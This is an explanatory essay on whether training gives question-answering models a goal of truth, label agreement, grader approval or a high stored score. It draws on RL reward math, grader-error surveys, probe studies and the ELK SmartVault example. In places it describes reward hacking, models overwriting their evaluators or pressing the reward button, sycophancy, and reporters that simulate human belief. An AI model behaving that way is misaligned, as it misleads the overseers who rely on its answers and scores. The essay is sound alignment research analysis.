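# What an accuracy goal could be about: true answers, matching labels, grader approval or the stored score

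## How a question-answerer is trained, and four things accuracy could mean

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Most such systems today are large language models, neural networks whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a model by scoring its answers and changing the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This training may give the model an accuracy goal: a disposition to choose answers or actions because it expects them to make its answers count as accurate, in some sense of "accurate". The goal could have any of four targets: that the answer is true, that it matches the answer a human recorded as correct, that the person or program judging it approves, or that the score stored afterwards is high.

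On most training questions, a single answer satisfies all four targets, so we can't tell from good scores which target a model has. Different answers satisfy different targets when the answer key is wrong, the judge accepts false answers or the software is faulty. A model can meet such cases during training and after it.

### From copying answers to earning scores

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge amount of text. Pretraining gives the model a lot of knowledge but doesn't teach it to answer questions consistently. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a model that has only been pretrained and receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on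 to the governor of Florida, a federal law on internet gambling and a note about the calendar for 2009.

Further training turns this text-completer into something that answers. The usual next stage is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write answers to a set of questions, and the answer on record as correct is the question's label. For a question *x* and a label made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training program computes a loss:

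L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the label in turn. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and its label, "Canberra", is a single token. The loss is 1.61 if the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. The model doesn't generate an answer at this stage, so there is none for anyone to judge. If the annotator had typed "Sydney", the same calculation would have raised the probability of "Sydney" instead.

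Reinforcement learning replaces copying with trial and scoring. The model writes an answer, a grader (a person, another model or a simple program) delivers a verdict, software turns the verdict into a number called the reward, and an update rule changes the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes its reasoning model of that name, sets out one widely used version. The model produces 16 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, a rule-based program finds the final result in each answer, checks it against the known one and assigns a reward rᵢ. The update rule then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

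Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive Aᵢ, the answer's "advantage", makes that answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers earn 1 and 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each successful answer gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. When all 16 earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in this example would be +0.75 and −0.25.

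Both calculations use only rewards, with no term for whether an answer is true, and a reward can include more than a judgment of accuracy. DeepSeek trained its first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with an accuracy reward and an equally weighted format reward for placing its reasoning between the required tags.

When a simple rule can't check the answer to a question, developers often use a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons between answers to predict which ones a judge would prefer. In the standard method that Lambert describes, human labelers make the comparisons. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged four times each, so "approval" at that stage meant one network's prediction of another's preferences. The company did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found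 that they were prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without doing the task well.

### The chain from fact to weight update

Put in causal order, the steps behind a reward look like this:

fact → annotator's belief → label → grader's verdict → stored score → weight update

Canberra is the capital of Australia. An annotator believes this and types "Canberra" into a dataset as the label. The system's answer first enters the process when a grader compares it with that label and accepts it. Software then stores a 1, and the system's weights change.

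Each target belongs to a different link. A goal of truth concerns the fact; a goal of label match concerns what the annotator recorded, including typing errors; a goal of approval concerns the grader's favorable verdict; and a goal about the stored score concerns the resulting number. The fact and the label are usually settled before the system answers, while the verdict and the score result from its answer. This difference affects what a capable system might do to secure them.

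*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic grading, identifies four places where errors can enter the chain: labels that are wrong or incomplete; the software that extracts the final answer from a response and prepares it for comparison; the checker or judge itself; and any access that lets the model alter the checker or its surroundings. The survey also points out that the intended reward is a choice. A lucky guess counts as accurate if accuracy means a correct final answer, but if the answer must also follow from valid reasoning, a grader that accepts the guess has made an error.

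The last two targets, grader approval and the stored score, are easy to confuse because "reward" can refer to either. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses the word for the literal variable in the training code, the score a reward model would assign, and doing well by the training criteria. The first is a stored score, while the second is closer to approval. OpenAI's alignment blog defines reward-seeking as behavior in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. "Grader" there covers a reward model in training, a scorer in a later test and a monitor watching the model in use. A reward-seeker in this sense might be aiming for approval or for the stored score.

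The stored score can exist in two copies. Training software often writes rewards to a log file for people to inspect and separately passes them to the update rule. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training favors some motivations over others, considers a model that raises the score in the log but not the copy passed to the update rule. Training would not reinforce that behavior, because the log isn't used to update the weights. "Stored score" refers to both copies, and the distinction matters only when they differ.

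### The strawberry and the button

Developers who reward the answer "Canberra" mean to reward it for being true, but nothing in the reward itself records that intention. A thought experiment from outside question-answering illustrates this. In his 2016 wiki article *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky imagines engineers who want an AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach the system what they mean, User1 places various objects on the pedestal, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there. Each press is supposed to mark an example of what the engineers want.

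Each button press has a long series of causes. A farm grew the strawberry, User1 carried it to the pedestal, and User2 saw it, judged it to be a strawberry and moved her hand. Several concepts therefore sort the examples almost equally well. The system could learn "strawberries", "objects that come from strawberry farms", "objects that make User2 think of a strawberry" or "whatever leads to the button going down". The engineers meant the fruit, but each press is also evidence for the concepts based on other causes in the series.

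The concepts no longer cover the same cases once the system starts supplying its own objects. A realistic plastic strawberry would get User2 to press the button, and a small robot could sprout legs, run over and press it itself. Experimenting won't correct the system, because if it tries the plastic strawberry to find out whether that counts, User2 presses the button and the result is positive. Yudkowsky also argues that concepts closer to the button fit the examples better, because they can cover accidents such as User2 slipping on a banana peel and labeling a scarf as a strawberry.

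The four targets are a convenient division of a chain that has more than four links, and both ends can be divided further. Yudkowsky's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a companion article, contrasts a goal about a strawberry with a goal about the pattern of pixels that a strawberry produces. A photograph held up to the webcam would satisfy the second goal. *Environmental goals*, also on Arbital, covers the steps after the button is pressed, using the example of an apricot on a plate. A system could change how the physical button affects the signal it receives, or take over the channel that carries the signal.

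In question-answering, the fruit corresponds to the true answer, User2's impression to a human or machine judgment, and the button press to the stored score. The match is not exact, because User2 decides what the object is and presses the button in one act, whereas in question-answering one person often writes down the correct answer and a separate grader later judges the model's answer.

### An answer key, or a verdict after reading

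That separation gives two set-ups. In the answer-key set-up, the labels exist before the system answers, and the grader only compares the answers with them. In the read-and-judge set-up, the grader reads the answer and then decides how good it is.

*Olmo 3* used both arrangements on a single model. For mathematics, a program cleaned up the answer, compared it with a reference using algebra software, and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For open-ended conversation, another language model, Qwen3 32B, scored the answer between 0 and 1 without a reference. When a conversational prompt came with a reference answer, the judge also received it, which mixed the two arrangements.

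With a fixed answer key, nothing in an answer can change the label. Being persuasive therefore doesn't help a false answer, though a quirk in the program that compares answers with labels still may. Matching the label and being approved nearly coincide, since the program approves an answer when it finds that the answer matches the label.

Under read-and-judge, the grader uses the answer itself as evidence of what is correct, so a false answer can be approved because it seems right. A true answer can include an argument or source that corrects the grader's mistaken belief, whereas it can't correct a mistake in a fixed key. Read-and-judge doesn't require a label, so a goal of matching labels has to be about the answer an annotator would have recorded.

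### Five questions that separate the targets

The table below shows which answer a system with each target would prefer if it knew the circumstances in the second column. A system unaware of a fault would have no reason to respond to it.

| Question | Circumstances | Truth | Label match | Approval | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | The label is "Canberra", and checker and software work properly | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Canberra |
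| What is the largest desert on Earth? | The label is wrong: the annotator wrote "the Sahara" | Antarctica | The Sahara | The Sahara | The Sahara |
| Why does Earth have seasons? | No key; the judge prefers a fluent account based on distance from the Sun. An annotator would have written "the tilt of Earth's axis" | Axial tilt | Axial tilt | Distance from the Sun | Distance from the Sun |
| What is 3 divided by 6? | The label is "0.5"; the checker compares characters and rejects "1/2" | Either form | Either form, if equal values count as a match | 0.5 | 0.5 |
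| What is the chemical symbol for sodium? | The label is "Na" and the checker accepts it, but a fault stores 0 for accepted answers and 1 for rejected ones | Na | Na | Na | Anything the checker rejects |

The desert question separates the true answer from the label, the verdict and the stored score. The seasons question separates the label from the verdict, and the sodium question separates the verdict from the stored score. The arithmetic question separates the goals less sharply. A system that aims only for true answers could write either "0.5" or "1/2", so it loses reward some of the time by writing "1/2".

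Most of these circumstances are common in practice. Gupta and Joshi report annotation errors in 62% of a sample from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of judgments on steps in mathematical reasoning. Some judges have approved a response that was just a colon. Gupta and Joshi also cite a language-model judge that produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) on the mathematics test MATH-500, where a rule-based checker produced none.

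Rule-based checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers, usually over language, formatting or notation. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of rejections, so it is a poor guide to how often correct answers are rejected; on MATH-500, the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4%. Acceptance also depends heavily on a checker's settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

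The reversed score for sodium is a hypothetical fault, chosen because it leaves the verdict unchanged. The closest real cases in the survey are training environments where the model can overwrite the program that evaluates it. When it does, both the verdict and the score are wrong.

### Knowing, reporting and having a goal

A system can give the right answer without having truth as a goal, and it can also have information about the right answer that doesn't show up in the answer it gives. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a clear example of the latter. The task was to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and half of the conclusions did not. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet its output scores, the numbers from which it picks between YES and NO, were more favorable to YES for valid conclusions than for invalid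 ones. Moving the cutoff between the two words alone raised accuracy to 81%.

The gap can be much larger. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a model ranked the correct answer to a question above every incorrect candidate and still failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Neither result requires a motive for withholding answers. A badly placed cutoff is a fault in the output stage, which a model can have whatever its goal, or with no goal at all.

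*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) draws a related distinction between accuracy and honesty. It asks a model for its view under a neutral prompt, treats a consistent reply as the model's belief, and then asks again under a prompt that pressures it to deceive. Accuracy is whether the belief matches the facts, and honesty is whether the model's statement under pressure matches the belief. A model can therefore have either quality without the other.

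Neither measure shows which of the four is the system's target. Knowing the truth helps with all of them, because true answers usually match the label, win the grader's approval and get a high stored score. A system that aims for approval would also report honestly wherever its grader can tell a true answer from a false one.

People disagree about whether trained models have goals at all. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model only maps inputs to outputs probabilistically, that reasons do not guide those outputs, and that drawing one of several outputs at random is not choosing. Keshet's subject is moral responsibility, which requires much more than an accuracy goal as defined above. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a weaker notion, in which a motivation toward X is a pattern of computation that favors actions it predicts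 will lead to X. Calling a model an "X-seeker" helps predict its outputs from its inputs, and does not imply that any part of the network is structured like a belief or a desire. A model could have an accuracy goal of this kind without having anything Keshet requires of an agent.

The thin notion excludes mere habit. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, illustrate the difference with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets it outside, or it may be acting on what its owner will believe. One way to find out is to watch what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably just been conditioned.

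By the same reasoning, a model that has only acquired a habit of answering "Canberra" has no accuracy goal, however good its scores. A model that would switch to "Sydney" on learning that the key contained "Sydney" comes closer to having one, though its target is something other than the truth. The four targets are competing accounts of what an accuracy goal would be about, if a model has one. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind caution that it is difficult at best to determine what beliefs and goals current language models have, and that the question may have no determinate answer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a more favorable view of using goals to explain and predict behavior, but it also finds behavioral tests insufficient alone and pairs them with measurements of what the model represents internally.

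## The view that training selects truth

The simplest account of an accuracy goal is that a system trained on correct answers learns to aim for correct answers. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates this hope with a system that learns both to make money for its owner and to answer questions about the world. Its developers pick questions that people can answer reliably and train the system on those answers. Suppose the system later buys a stock because it has worked out that two companies' executives are holding merger talks. No annotator knew about the talks, so no label mentions them. A system following what Christiano calls the "intended policy" answers honestly and to the best of its ability, so it would still tell its owner about the talks.

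Christiano reports, based on many conversations with machine-learning researchers, that a large share of the optimists expect some training strategy to make capable models generalize to giving true answers. Many alignment researchers doubt this, because a system that predicts what a human would answer also does well on the training questions. Four considerations support the optimists' view, some much more strongly than others.

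### Why truth might be an easy rule to learn

Correct answers about capital cities, chemical symbols and contract law have little in common except that they are correct. A system could learn a separate habit for each subject, but "give the correct answer" covers them all, along with subjects that never came up in training. If training favors one general rule over many narrow ones, that is a reason to think it selects truth over separate habits. It is not a reason to think training selects truth over "give the answer a human would give", which is just as general.

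A model already has a lot of knowledge from pretraining, because knowing the facts helps it predict text, so later training only has to connect questions to what it knows. A direct translator, meaning a reporter that puts what the model represents about the world into human terms, wouldn't need to learn anything new about Australia to answer "Canberra". However, pretraining also teaches a model a lot about what people tend to write, which helps it predict annotators.

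The optimists can also point out that careless annotators make different mistakes. If the mistakes follow no pattern, a model has to memorize them one by one, whereas a single body of knowledge predicts the correct labels. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a version of this idea by training small language models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured

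share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P over every wrong solution the error generator could produce)

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for the correct solution. When the errors came from one false rule, applied consistently, a model of the same size scored 48.8%, slightly below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were shorter. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions even when the errors were random.

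In a further experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was 54% to 57% when the errors were random. It fell to between 43% and 45% when the choice of wrong answer depended on a single digit in the problem, a pattern the models could learn. Even then, the correct answer was more probable than the wrong answer used in the training data.

These models learned by predicting text, with no grader, and they are tiny by current standards. Weak-to-strong training, in which a capable model learns from a less capable one's labels, tests a related idea on larger models. Taken at face value, the small models' results support the argument when the label errors are careless slips, but not when they are shared misconceptions. Even with slips, a system that aims to match the labels can't predict the random errors either, so its best guess is usually the true answer.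 Scattered errors therefore don't make training favor aiming for the truth over aiming to match the labels.

Finally, the developers of a language model can tell it what they want, whereas Yudkowsky's engineers could only press a button. They can write "give the true answer, even if you expect the grader to reject it". That instruction separates truth from approval, which examples cannot do if the two agree in all of them. But scoring continues after the instruction, and if graders keep rewarding a popular falsehood, training pushes the model toward it despite the instruction.

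### Many wordings, one label

One objection is that an annotator could write the same answer in many ways. A system that copies labels has to match the wording the annotator chose, so it seems to need a model of the annotator from the start.

The loss used in imitation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a model gives Canberra a total probability of 0.9, split equally among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". If the label is the single word, the model has given it a probability of 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. A model that was no better at geography but had learned to predict one-word answers could give the label 0.9, for a loss of 0.11, and nearly all the improvement would come from predicting how annotators write.

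Still, a model can learn how annotators write without deferring to what they believe. It can learn that they prefer one-word answers and take the word itself from its knowledge of geography. The pressure also depends on the training method. Yes-or-no questions leave little choice of wording, and a checker that treats equivalent expressions as equal, like the one Olmo 3's developers used for mathematics, removes much of the remaining pressure. Christiano himself suggests comparing answers in pairs instead of imitating them, and updating the model only when one answer is unambiguously worse. Training would then treat two good wordings of the same fact alike. He thinks this approach still has a lot of problems.

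The objection still holds in one respect, because a system that models how annotators write has a start on modeling what they believe. That makes matching the labels easier to learn, but the system could still learn to aim for true answers.

### Saying what is true and reporting a belief

"Truth" could mean that the system says what is true or that it reports what it believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use the example of a system that reads measurements from a weather station and answers questions about the weather. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", and the system has no way of knowing. If it answers "there is no wind" on a windy day, it reports its belief honestly but says something false. To give the true answer, it would have to be dishonest about what it believes.

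Language models can be in the same position. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes experiments that implant false facts in models, including through further training, and then examine what the models represent as true. One question in the paper is about the equation for gravitational attraction. A model that accepts the wrong equation is honest when it states that equation and dishonest when it states the right one.

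A correct answer key rewards true answers, so it rewards honesty only where the system's beliefs are right. If the developers check the weather system's answers against a second station, its honest but false answer of "no wind" earns no reward. But a system that aims at truth can only answer from its own beliefs, so it nearly always gives the same answer as a system that aims at honesty. The main difference is that aiming at truth gives the system a reason to improve its beliefs, for example by getting the gauge repaired.

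Friedl and colleagues show that correct feedback can, under certain conditions, give a system an incentive to answer honestly. They also prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect. A system that simulates the evaluation can give the same answers as an honest one throughout training, so the feedback can't distinguish the two. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each result is, which is what the optimists' claim is about.

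### Looking for truth inside the model

The case for the intended policy would be much weaker if models had no representation of truth apart from what people say. Researchers look for such a representation with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. They usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

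In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on simple factual statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes ranked negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards, so they had learned something about phrasing. This problem went away in the middle layers.

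Probes scored lower on statements that took several steps to judge. On statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, a probe trained on that task scored 0.82, and one trained on the two-city version scored 0.57. Asking the model "Is the following correct?" before each statement helped some probes work on other tasks. With that question, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic scored 0.96 on facts about cities. This is some evidence that models understand words like "correct" across subjects.

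*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of truths in the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the others. They mostly failed on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these answers, the researchers asked the model a science or mathematics question, asked it again after a user claiming expertise had endorsed an answer, and looked for cases where the model switched to the user's answer. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, so the earlier failures don't show that a general representation of truth is missing.

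The fictional category is a reason for caution, because "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true in these data although no such event took place. A probe that classifies it as true might be tracking what an informed speaker would say in the context. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives a similarly deflationary account, describing the "truth" that earlier work found in models as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. *Not One Belief* (2026) notes a further risk, that a probe learns the task it was trained on and reveals little about what the model's activations encode.

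Role-play helps separate a speaker's opinion from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models playing historical characters on statements such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which is false but which Darwin would have believed. Probe scores were scaled so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on a character's answers made it identify as the character 98.4% of the time, but raised the scores of falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05.

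The same researchers also measured emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model's behavior broadly worse. In that case, false statements about historical atrocities moved by 0.28. Training can therefore change what a model represents as true, but role-play mostly changes what it says, though falsehoods that the character would have believed did score consistently higher than falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may be tracking a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

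von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested that worry directly. They collected true answers from models acting as a normal assistant and false answers from the same models acting as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most existing probes separated the two sets well, but the character prompt alone was enough to give the answer away. The researchers therefore also placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt.

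In three further tests, the true answer lacked something that usually accompanies truth. In the likelihood test, earlier examples made the false answer more probable than the true one. In the opinion test, the model played a character who privately held the false belief. In the compliance test, only the false answer followed a formatting instruction. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the eight existing probes and for a new one.

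| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Opinion | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict supplied information | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
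| Facts, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every existing probe failed at least one of the three tests, so the objection is right about many published results. The new probe, in the last row, passed all three. Its success on likelihood and compliance is unsurprising, because its training data included questions on which the false answer was both more likely and more compliant. Its score of 0.976 on the character answers is better evidence, because it never trained on those characters. This score suggests that these models represent something that differs from the speaker's opinion and from plausibility in context. Other confounders may remain, since on Google's Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 on the character answers.

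That something may be the model's belief, whether or not the belief is true. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the normal assistant got wrong, so the truth and the model's usual answer coincide throughout their data. They differ for the false facts implanted in *Believe It or Not*, where the probes followed the model. The probes scored these facts as largely true in multiple-choice questions, and less strongly so in chats. A system that simply reported this representation would be honest, but it would repeat the model's mistakes.

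### Representing truth without aiming at it

Knowing the truth helps with all four targets, so these findings don't show which one a model has. In the likelihood test, for example, the prompt contained several examples of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded false ones. The models became more likely to answer falsely, even though the new probe could still tell true answers from false ones perfectly. The models may have been following the rule or copying the examples, but in either case they still represented the truth.

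Showing that truth is the goal would require evidence about how the model uses the representation. If a model chooses answers because it expects them to be true, changing what it represents as true should change its answers, and changing only what it expects a grader to accept should not.

Ying and colleagues tried the first half of this on Llama-3.1-8B. They added a truth direction (the pattern that a probe uses to separate true from false) to the model's activations and measured how much this changed log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer) on factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the difference by only 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by only 0.07. The researchers suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would make it a poor tool for this test. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference even more,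 which fits that explanation. The experiment gives no evidence that a general representation of truth guides the model toward correct answers.

*Not One Belief* describes a study by Kumaran that found a similar split in how models use confidence. Models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The calibrated probabilities that the models gave to their answers did track correctness.

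### Scientist AI: making truth a separate variable

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to change training so that it distinguishes truth from what people say. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out their original proposal for a system called Scientist AI, argues that we can't trust an AI trained to imitate humans to produce true statements. It argues that the system should predict both what appears directly in the data and the hidden causes of that data, including whether what people say is true.

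Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, work out the design. Software first sorts the training data into two kinds of record. Measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a communication act, a record that a particular source said something. "The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is a true record of a false claim. For each claim X, the system must then consider "X is true" as one possible explanation of why someone said X. Training pushes its predictions toward

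Pₙ(·) = P₀(·  | Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any data, and Dₙ is the set of n records. The result is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the evidence. Users ask about "X is true", and the system doesn't answer with what someone would say about X.

A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose X is a popular belief that has an even chance of being true. People assert it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. After hearing one person assert X, the probability that X is true is

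0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The probability that the next person will also assert X is 0.53 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.8 = 0.85. A system that imitates people should usually say X, while one that reports the hidden variable should say that X has only a 0.53 probability of being true.

Scientist AI is not meant to have an accuracy goal in the sense used here. Bengio and colleagues call the predictor "disinterested". Its training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer, and its answers should depend only on the prior, the data and the limits of the model. If the design worked, the predictor would give accurate answers without choosing them in order to be accurate.

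The argument for its accuracy assumes that at least one causal model the system can express is correct, that the data become more informative about the world as they grow, and that nobody has selected the data to steer the system's conclusions. The guarantees hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation, so a real system would need safety margins and would sometimes have to decline to answer. The sorting software is still a list of requirements, with no finished algorithm.

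Bengio and colleagues make two more assumptions about the meaning of "X is true". The first is that facts will explain what people say better than the alternatives, because one fact can explain many statements in many contexts. The second is that the factual way of phrasing things will carry over to subjects where the system rarely sees a direct observation. They say both need empirical testing. Shared errors are the hard case for the first assumption, since "people were taught X" can explain a thousand identical statements as simply as "X is true". In ordinary training, Krestnikov's models gave a consistent false rule about as much probability as the correct one.

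Bengio and colleagues also accept that their design, Scientist AI, only partly solves the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. The system could hold beliefs it can't express as statements, and these wouldn't show up in its explanations. Friedl and colleagues say their own results apply to Scientist AI too, even though it isn't an agent.

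## The view that training selects agreement with human labels

A question-answering system can get a perfect score in training by working out what a person would conclude and giving that as its answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how training could produce such a system even if every label is correct. The paper, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, is about how to train a model to report what it knows about events its developers can't observe.

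### The SmartVault

Their main example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and so many moving parts that no person could work out how to operate them all, so an AI system does. The core of the system is a neural network, called the predictor, that predicts what the camera will show, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure chooses the actions with the best predicted rating.

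Some actions lead to a video that looks good even though the diamond is missing. For example, the vault might let a thief put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor would almost certainly have to represent the screen somewhere in its calculations, but the people rating the video see only a diamond on a pedestal.

The developers therefore want to ask whether the diamond is still there. They add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. To train it, they need questions that people can answer with confidence. They could put a weak AI in charge of the vault, so that every attempt at tampering is obvious, and have people label what happened. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI tampers in ways that no person can detect.

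What the reporter learns depends on how the predictor and the people each represent the world. Christiano and colleagues suppose that both use a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which others each variable's probability depends on. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. A person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Real models are messier, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would make an honest reporter easier to train.

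In the vault example, the intended policy is a direct translator, which computes the person's variables from the predictor's. To locate the diamond, it searches the points in space for the one the diamond occupies, then picks the human category that covers that point. If the predictor places the diamond in a thief's bag, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, whatever appears on camera.

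A human simulator takes only the footage, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It then calculates what a person who saw them would believe and gives that as its answer. If the screen would fool a person, it answers that the diamond is safe.

### Why correct labels leave a tie

Write zᵢ for the predictor's internal state in training case i, and qᵢ for the question. The loss of a reporter r is

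L(r) = the sum over all i of ℓ(r(zᵢ, qᵢ), labelᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far an answer is from the label. Suppose that every label is correct and that the predictor has understood every training case. The direct translator then returns the label each time, because the label is true. The human simulator returns it too, because the label is what a person concluded. The two losses are equal, and they stay equal however many labels of this kind the developers add.

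| Case | In the training data? | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief clumsily covers the lens and takes the diamond | Yes | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief puts up a perfect screen and takes the diamond | No | Safe | Gone | Safe |

A single wrong label would break the tie in favor of the human simulator, which can copy the mistake.

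The same tie arises for a system that learns from a human engineer's labels whether pieces of code are correct. "Predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" are equally good rules until somebody submits code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues, who describe this example, call a reporter that follows the second, wrong rule an "evaluation simulator", since the evaluator need not be human. Their impossibility theorem assumes a training strategy that does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training. But actual training usually has an inductive bias, meaning that it favors some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

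Developers could try to break the tie with better labels. In one strategy that Christiano and colleagues consider, a human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans and then labels the result. If the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities, the operator might exploit number 9 while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the answer wrong. One that imitates an ideal observer, who checks all hundred, gets it right but would still miss an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

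AI assistants could teach people more facts about transistors, but training may give the predictor knowledge using fewer resources than people would need to acquire it through science, even with AI help. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed people that the developers have the resources to teach. Later discussions of the problem usually use "human simulator" to mean this stronger version.

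### Reusing a model of people

If the labels fit both reporters equally well, training selects the human simulator when it is easier to learn. It may be easier partly because the machinery for predicting people may already exist. A predictor of scenes with people in them needs to model what people do and say, as a pretrained language model already does. Christiano and colleagues think it almost inevitable that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor will reuse this machinery.

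*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, an essay about work done with Christiano, makes the comparison more exact by describing a hypothetical model that deduces statements about the world and then turns them into an answer in one of two ways. The "honest embedding" converts the question into the model's internal terms, finds the answer and converts it back into English. The "mimicry embedding" searches the deductions for a statement of the form "the human answers A to question Q" and outputs A. The mimicry embedding can treat the question as a string of characters, so it never has to connect the word "diamond" with anything.

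The essay assumes that training favors rules with short descriptions. In the simplest version, each extra bit of description halves a rule's starting probability. An honest embedding that took 20 more bits to describe than the mimicry embedding would start out about a million times less probable, and equal losses would leave that ratio unchanged.

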